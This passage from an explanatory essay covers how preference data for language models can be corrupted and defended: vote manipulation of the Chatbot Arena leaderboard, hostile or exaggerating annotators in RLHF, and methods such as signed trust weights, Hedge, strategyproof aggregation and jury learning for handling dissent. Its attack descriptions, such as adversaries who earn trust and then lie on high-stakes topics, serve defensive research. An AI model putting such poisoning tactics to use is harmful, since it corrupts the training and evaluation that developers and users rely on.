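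These figures are less alarming than they sound. The deletion only replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top of the ranking, and the two were practically tied. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to be statistically clear, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. An ordinary voter can't delete or reverse other people's votes. All of this work used simulations, and in early 2025 Chatbot Arena said it knew of no real attempts to manipulate its ranking.

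### Protecting a leaderboard

The simplest defences make each vote more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating* estimates that the simulated attack would cost about $440 on a site with no protection, mostly for building the classifier. Requiring people to log in and limiting each account's activity would force an attacker to obtain many accounts. Chatbot Arena already had some protections and was adding others.

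A site can also check whether a voter's choices are plausible for an ordinary user. This exposes an attacker who supports the target and votes at random on other pairs. The check fails if she follows the public ranking on those pairs, because her votes look normal. The researchers propose publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copies it can be detected. However, honest readers would also get a less accurate ranking.

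Fleisig and colleagues tried changing the formula instead, giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. This cut the largest rise caused by added copies from 15 places to eight, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Some evidence from real elections suggests that the idea helps. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count, and candidates' supporters there have gained from tactical votes and nominations. Nauru uses a version that gives much less credit for low rankings, and the same tactics seem far less effective there.

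A site could defend against skewed prompts by grouping them by language or subject and giving each group equal weight. But an attacker can look for a grouping that the site hasn't thought of. When Fleisig and colleagues sorted prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics rather than by language, they could still raise a model by up to 14 places.

### Counting hostile feedback in reverse

A developer who knows which source each comparison came from can try to learn which sources are hostile. In TriTrust-PBRL, Hosseini and colleagues give each source a *signed weight*, α, and assume that

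P(source prefers A to B) = σ(α(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the choice formula with α in place of β, except that α can be negative. If A's reward is two points higher than B's, a source with an α of 1 prefers A 88% of the time. A source with an α of 0 does so half the time, and one with an α of −1 only 12% of the time. The system therefore trusts the first source's feedback, ignores the second's and inverts the third's.

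The system learns the rewards and the weights together. After each comparison, a source's α moves in proportion to

(actual choice − predicted probability) × reward difference

with a choice of A counting as 1 and a choice of B as 0. Suppose A leads by two points and a source's α is 0, so the predicted probability is 0.5. If the source picks A, the product is +1 and α rises. If it picks B, the product is −1 and α falls. A source that answers at random is pushed neither way on average. If its α has drifted up to 1, a choice of A gives +0.24 and a choice of B gives −1.76, so on average α moves back towards zero.

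These updates use the rewards to estimate how trustworthy each source is, but the system learns the rewards from the sources. If it had every reward backwards, it would distrust the honest sources and trust the hostile ones, and a robot trained on those rewards would try to fail at its task. The data can't reveal this mistake, because the formula contains only the product of α and the reward difference. Reversing the sign of every reward and every α leaves all the predictions unchanged. The Dawid–Skene method can reverse every label because of the same identifiability problem.

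Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by choosing the starting point. Their stabilised method begins with equal rewards for everything and equal positive weights for all sources, so the first update is roughly a majority vote. Once the rewards lean the right way, honest sources gain weight, which pushes the rewards further in that direction. The table shows how often the method found the right direction in 200 runs, compared with a version that starts from large random rewards.

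| Sources | Random start | Stabilised start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 answering at random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 62.5% | 0% |

The stabilised method thus works only when reliable sources outnumber hostile ones. With ten sources, it succeeded in about 99% of runs when they did, and performed about as well as chance when the numbers were equal. Sources that answer at random mostly don't count towards either side, so three reliable sources can outweigh two hostile ones even if the other five are guessing.

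### From weights to robots

Hosseini and colleagues then used TriTrust-PBRL to train simulated robots. In one task, an arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four sources always favoured the worse attempt. The arm reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for an arm trained on the true reward. A standard method that treats all sources as equally reliable stayed near zero. A method that filters out suspicious comparisons reached about half the success rate of TriTrust-PBRL, probably because discarding a false comparison also discards the information it contains.

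A consistently hostile source can be more useful than one that guesses. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, the robot scored 533 with two reliable sources, two guessing and one hostile. It scored 263 when a third guessing source replaced the hostile one. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

The method has more trouble with a source that lies only some of the time. In the experiments, such a source received a weight near or slightly above zero, so the system ignored most of its feedback rather than inverting it. Under the formula, a source that reverses half of its answers at random should have an α of 0, because it is indistinguishable from one that guesses. For a source that reverses a quarter of its answers, the best α at a reward difference of two is about 0.4.

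Both of these sources lie at random. An adversary who lies only about one topic, which accounts for 2% of her comparisons, would have an α of about 0.93, and her false comparisons would count almost as much as truthful ones. Hosseini and colleagues leave situation-dependent weights to future work.

The researchers also simulated all of the annotators, and none of the hostile ones changed their behaviour in response to the method. A real adversary could exploit a negative α by starting to tell the truth. No simulated annotator disagreed for a good reason either, and the researchers warn that inverting a dissenter's feedback could override a legitimate minority view.

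### When the system sees what happened

Without a reliable majority, a system needs some other way to tell truth from lies. Seeing the correct answer after each piece of advice is enough, even if nearly all the advisers are hostile. *Hedge*, an algorithm that Freund and Schapire published in 1997, works as follows:

1. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, the system picks an adviser at random, with a probability proportional to her weight, and follows her advice.
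3. It then sees the right answer and multiplies the weight of every adviser who was wrong by exp(−η), where η is a small positive number.

The algorithm's *regret* is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single adviser. With N advisers and T rounds, a suitable η keeps the expected regret to at most

√((T/2) ln N)

With ten advisers and 1,000 rounds, the system should make at most about 34 more mistakes than the best adviser, even if the other nine are hostile and work together. If the best adviser is wrong 50 times, the system should be wrong at most about 84 times, or 8.4% of the time.

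The proof follows the total weight of all the advisers. Let m be the number of mistakes the best adviser makes, and M the number the system is expected to make. The best adviser ends with a weight of exp(−ηm), so the total can't be lower than that. But whenever the system is likely to be wrong, much of the weight belongs to advisers who are about to lose some of it. The total therefore ends no higher than N exp(−ηM + η²T/8). Comparing the two limits gives

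M − m ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

and setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the right-hand side as small as possible. In the example, η is 0.136, so each mistake costs an adviser about 13% of her weight.

An adversary who poses as many people gains little against Hedge, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of advisers. If she adds 990 false accounts to the original ten advisers, the limit rises from 34 mistakes to 59. Under a majority vote, the same accounts would let her control every decision.

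An adversary can do more damage by earning trust before she lies. Suppose she is right for 900 rounds and then lies for 100, while an honest adviser is wrong 5% of the time. When the lies begin, she has made 45 fewer mistakes, and she keeps the larger weight for about 47 more rounds. The guarantee still holds, because her earlier good advice saved the system about as many mistakes as her lies cause. However, the guarantee counts all mistakes equally. If she gives good advice about trivial matters and lies when the stakes are high, the system can stay within the limit and still suffer a serious loss.

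An adversary who lies about one topic can also remain the best adviser overall. The system could run a separate copy of Hedge for each topic, but each copy would have fewer rounds to learn from. With ten advisers, the limit is about 11 mistakes over 100 rounds (11%), compared with about 34 over 1,000 rounds (3.4%).

A learner that sees outcomes can therefore do without a reliable majority of advisers, provided that at least one adviser is good and the adversary can't falsify the outcomes. A chatbot's developer rarely sees real outcomes, and a user's thumbs-up is just more feedback.

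A few outcomes may be enough, though, if the system needs them only to tell whether its learned rewards have the right sign. Suppose TriTrust-PBRL has learned rewards that rank 80% of pairs correctly, or 20% if the signs are reversed. Taking the majority result of 11 comparisons with known answers would identify the right sign about 99% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues mention external checks of this kind as future work.

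### Annotators who exaggerate

Some annotators mislead a system without wanting it to fail. They want it to suit them, and exaggerate their preferences to outweigh other people's.

Suppose five annotators each make the same number of comparisons between cautious and bold answers. Four prefer the cautious answer 40% of the time, and the fifth prefers it 73% of the time. If all five answer honestly, the cautious answer wins 46.6% of the comparisons. That share rises to 52% if the fifth always chooses the cautious answer. RLHF then magnifies the difference. With a penalty strength τ of 0.2 and a model that starts evenly divided, the final model gives the cautious answer 34% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

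A training method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to RLHF, along with a weaker version in which an annotator can gain at most a small amount, ε, by misreporting. In the example, a developer could estimate each annotator's preference separately and use the median. The median is 40% whether or not the fifth annotator exaggerates, so she has no reason to.

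The drawback of the median is that it ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose the bold answer is worth one point more than the cautious one to three annotators, while the cautious answer is worth ten points more to the other two. The cautious answer would produce 20 points of benefit and the bold one only 3. The median selects the bold answer, which gives up 17 points, or 3.4 per annotator. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measures this loss as the average benefit given up compared with the best possible model. A rule that added up the reported points would choose the cautious answer if everyone were honest, but the three could then win by claiming that the bold answer was worth ten points to them too.

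In theory, a rule can use payments to count strong feelings without rewarding exaggeration. The VCG mechanism does this by charging people for the loss that their reports impose on others, but a developer who used it would have to charge annotators for their opinions.

With many annotators, a single person has little reason to exaggerate. If one annotator among 500 chose the cautious answer every time, instead of 73% of the time, that answer's overall share would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. If a hundred of them did the same, the share would rise by 5.4 points, as much as one annotator could raise it in the group of five.

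## When a dissenting teacher is not an unreliable one

Credibility scores for annotators rest on an argument with three premises:

1. Each question has a right answer.
2. An annotator who departs from that answer has made an error.
3. An annotator who keeps departing from it has low credibility.

A system should therefore give such an annotator less weight, or even treat her answers as evidence for the opposite. A developer with no answer key also has to treat the consensus as the right answer.

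### A scan, a joke and an election

A photograph of a diabetic patient's retina satisfies the first two premises, because the eye either has the tiny haemorrhages and other damage of diabetic retinopathy or it doesn't. But consensus can be a poor guide to the truth. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish specialists assessed 670 eyes and all agreed on 385. They mostly agreed about healthy patients, but they agreed on severity for only two of the 36 patients whose disease was worse than mild. A specialist who noticed faint damage that the other two missed would repeatedly disagree with the majority about the eyes that most need treatment.

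Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had retinal specialists work through their disagreements until they all agreed, then measured the errors of majority votes against that consensus. This process gives a lone dissenter a chance to show the others what she saw, which a vote does not.

Suppose a joke about a religious custom offends 20% of people. An offended annotator is one of that 20%, so her reaction doesn't contradict the figure. Whether her answer is an error depends on the question. "Yes" is correct if the form asks "Does this offend you?" but wrong if it asks "Would most people find this offensive?"

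The political case, from *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The election result is a fact, but whether a chatbot should discuss it is not a factual question. An annotator who always favours refusal may know who won, so her answers are no evidence of how reliable she is.

### Three jobs an annotator might have

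Coyne distinguishes three models of what annotators do. Under the *extension* model, they apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. Under the *evidence* model, they help the developer learn about the world or about what a community thinks. Under the *authority* model, they have standing to settle a question because they represent the wider population, and the developer has reason to follow their decision even while disagreeing with it.

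The models imply different treatment of an annotator who keeps disagreeing.

| The annotators' job | What persistent dissent may mean | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | She misunderstands the developer's policy | Retrain her or remove her |
| Give evidence about a fact | She is mistaken, or knows something the others don't | Check her expertise and her record |
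| Give evidence about a community's views | Part of the community agrees with her | Count her in proportion |
| Exercise authority | She is using her vote | Count it under a fair rule, even if she loses |

The retina case requires evidence about a fact, the joke requires evidence about a community, and the election question requires authority. Coyne assigns style mainly to extension because a company has a legitimate interest in how its chatbot sounds.

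Developers have used more than one of these models. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. In 2022 research, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classifies this approach as evidence.

Mixing the models can cause three kinds of failure. *Self-defeat* occurs when parts of a project work against each other, as when a developer recruits annotators to represent a community and then removes those who disagree with the developer. *Fragmentation* occurs when instructions leave the annotators' job unclear. InstructGPT annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions did not specify whether to judge by company policy, community standards or their own views. Some apparent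 disagreement may then come from annotators answering different questions. *Misattribution* occurs when a developer publicly credits annotators with a decision it largely controlled, so that responsibility for any harm seems to shift to them.

Coyne identifies these failures by reading descriptions of past projects, and doesn't measure how much damage they did. Some mixtures of evidence, authority and extension are coherent. People accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to reach the truth and because of how courts select jurors, so the verdict combines evidence with authority. But authority and extension can't be combined, because a developer who overrules annotators whenever they disagree has given them no authority.

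The authority model is the hardest to put into practice. Coyne requires a random or representative group and a developer who consents to the group's decisions. Paid crowdworkers are seldom representative, and a developer who can change the rules at any time has given only weak consent.

### What happens to a 20% minority

Suppose ten annotators label jokes as offensive or acceptable. On 30% of the jokes, two are offended and eight aren't. On the rest, all ten have the same view. Each annotator reports their own view 95% of the time and otherwise clicks the wrong button.

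A majority vote labels nearly all the disputed jokes acceptable, so a model trained on these labels can't tell a joke that offends a fifth of people from one that offends nobody. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people who lose one vote have other chances to win, but here the same two people lose every time.

Reliability weighting further reduces the two dissenting annotators' influence. The eight match the consensus 95% of the time, but the two match it only 68% of the time (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5%). The log-odds rule gives each of the eight a weight of 2.94 and each of the two a weight of 0.75, so a fifth of the annotators hold 6% of the total weight. The low weight also applies to their answers on other questions, such as what a slang insult means, which they may understand better than the other eight.

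Even with equal weights, such methods can turn a split opinion into near certainty. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*, give the example of ten people who split six to four. If the Dawid–Skene method treats each person as 90% accurate, it gives the majority's answer a probability of 98.8%. That figure is sensible if the question is whether a photograph contains a car, but it greatly overstates the share of people who hold the majority opinion. In a simulation of estimating the share of people favouring each answer, Dawid–Skene was wrong by 41 percentage points on average, and simple vote shares by 2.

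Sign inversion happens only when an annotator contradicts the consensus more than half the time, so it doesn't affect the two annotators in this project. But suppose the developer sends out only the disputed jokes, because guidance is most useful there. The two judge jokes as they did before, but they now match the consensus only 5% of the time, so their weight is −2.94. The system counts each "offensive" from them as a full vote for "acceptable", and so treats a split of eight to two as unanimous.

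Hosseini and colleagues warn that a negative weight is appropriate only when annotators share an underlying objective, and that comparisons alone can't show whether they do.

Common filters make a similar mistake with real annotators. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers, who answer without doing the task properly. In one dataset, 123 people rated potentially harmful language, and in the other, 207 crowd workers answered a survey about their work. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of people, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine annotators. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than treating everyone as genuine.

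Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always clicks the most popular answer can agree with the majority more often than a careful dissenter. These results are a good reason not to remove people for disagreement alone, although the lists of spammers may contain mistakes and Fleisig and colleagues found only two suitable datasets.

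### Ways to keep the dissent

The simplest alternative is to record that 20% of annotators found a joke offensive and train the model to predict that share. The share still depends on who was recruited, so Ueda and colleagues adjusted it to match a balanced population. They also modified the Dawid–Skene method to estimate shares of opinion. When they mixed as many as 1,000 people who answered at random with 1,000 ordinary ones, the modified method's error grew less than that of simple vote shares. A developer can therefore discount careless answers without suppressing disagreement. But the modified method needs more data. In a simulation with 600 people, reweighting the votes worked better with 100 items, and applying the modified method to each group separately worked better with 150 or more.

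A website that knows how opinion on a comment is divided still has to decide whether to keep or remove it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three goals for chatbots: presenting the range of reasonable views, adopting a particular view on request, and reproducing a population's mixture of views. If 80% of people approve of a joke, reproducing the mixture would mean telling it in 80% of conversations, including some with people it offends. Presenting the range suits a political question better than a request for a joke.

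*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose views determine the result. The system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate any comment. The developer fills a jury's 12 seats by specifying jurors' traits, such as gender, race and politics. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating and takes the median of the juries' average ratings.

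On a scale from 0 to 4, these predictions missed individual ratings by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries, 16 of which the researchers could analyse. These juries gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset, and changed about 14% of the standard classifier's decisions. Most of the changed decisions were about more divisive comments, but the experiment doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

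Coyne counts jury learning as an example of authority, which seems generous because the developer chooses the jury's makeup and the system only predicts the judgments of people who never see the comment. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could choose a biased jury or use the jury to avoid blame. Jurors' private traits could leak, and a few jurors may not represent their group. Small groups also provide little data. Only 54 of the 11,262 annotators in the dataset's test portion were Hispanic conservative men.

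Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group of annotators. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), they typically group annotators by demographics or by similar choices. Training a model for each person would require more data than most people supply, so personalised methods describe each person as a mixture of shared components.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) found that the same amount of data and training improved the model's match with some groups more than with others. This need not be unfair, since the original model may already have been closer to some groups. However, the study left out respondents who fitted none of its 13 groups. Within each group, training favoured the most common answer and rejected the others, even those chosen by a large minority, so minority views can be lost again within a group.

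Another approach is to help people think before they answer. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had 21 people judge whether a character in an apple-picking game behaved respectfully, and nine others judge dilemmas for self-driving cars. A language model guessed what each person's judgements depended on, suggested other considerations and asked the person to respond. It then predicted the person's later judgements with 68% accuracy in the first study and 65% in the second, compared with 59% and 53% without the reflective part of the conversation.

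Conversations took 16 to 18 minutes on average. Some participants revised their idea of respect after reading the model's suggestions, while others kept theirs. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, so it may have shaped their views and produced part of the gain. Separate models are more useful when people disagree. For respect, a model trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance, while models trained on one person's labels reached 59%. People agreed more about the cars, and there a shared model working from images did better than individual ones, 77% to 67%.

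People can still dissent after reflection. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), five graduate students worked through the considerations behind requests on which annotators disagree. Two changed their ideal answer, two still wanted the chatbot to refuse, but with a reason or an offer of help, and one kept the same answer but added considerations. Five people are too few to show how often each outcome occurs.

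### When weighting is still right

Suppose instead that the dissenting 20% believe antibiotics cure colds. The votes split the same way as for the joke, but a chatbot that reproduced the split would misinform one user in five. If 80% held the belief, the chatbot would learn the error from a majority vote. Respect for differing values is no reason to preserve either mistake, and a developer who refuses to weight sources cannot prevent them.

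Annotators who dissent about values don't always hold settled convictions. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of answers, and found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the two at least twice. The paper interprets this as indecision. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers rewrite a question when annotators merely interpret it differently, and reserve pluralistic methods for disagreements that reflect genuine preferences.

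Protecting minorities also creates an opening for adversaries. If an attacker registered 55 accounts as Hispanic conservative men, the fake accounts would outnumber the real annotators from that group in Gordon and colleagues' test data, but make up only 0.5% of all annotators. A system that gave the group its own model or reserved seats would multiply the attacker's influence.

These risks justify checking sources, but they don't justify applying one credibility score to everything. A developer can weight people's medical judgements by their record on medicine and still give them equal votes on which jokes are acceptable. Coyne similarly recommends separate training processes for separate qualities. Separate training costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when the qualities conflict.

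### Correcting a preference or overriding it

Some preferences depend on a factual mistake. An annotator may prefer a confident answer about a medicine because she assumes that confident answers are accurate. If she wants accuracy, giving her choice less weight serves her goal. But if she prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one because she likes bluntness, a developer who corrects for that preference replaces her taste with another. Adjusting β for a suspected cognitive bias can have either effect, depending on why she made the choice.

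Whether discarding an annotator's answer overrides her also depends on her job. If the developer gave her authority over the question, discarding her vote overrides her even when the developer's answer is better. If she agreed to apply company policy, discarding her answer doesn't override her, because nobody asked for her own preference. Coyne warns that having annotators apply company policy can still be paternalistic, since a few developers then decide for everyone who uses the system.

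Where possible, the developer can show the annotator the proposed correction, explain the reasons for it, and ask whether she accepts it. Her agreement is only partial evidence, because a suggestion can shape her view as well as clarify it. If she learns that the confident answer is false and still prefers it, the developer can reasonably refuse to train on her choice, because the chatbot will advise other people about their medicines. But the developer should present that decision as its own, not as what the annotators wanted.
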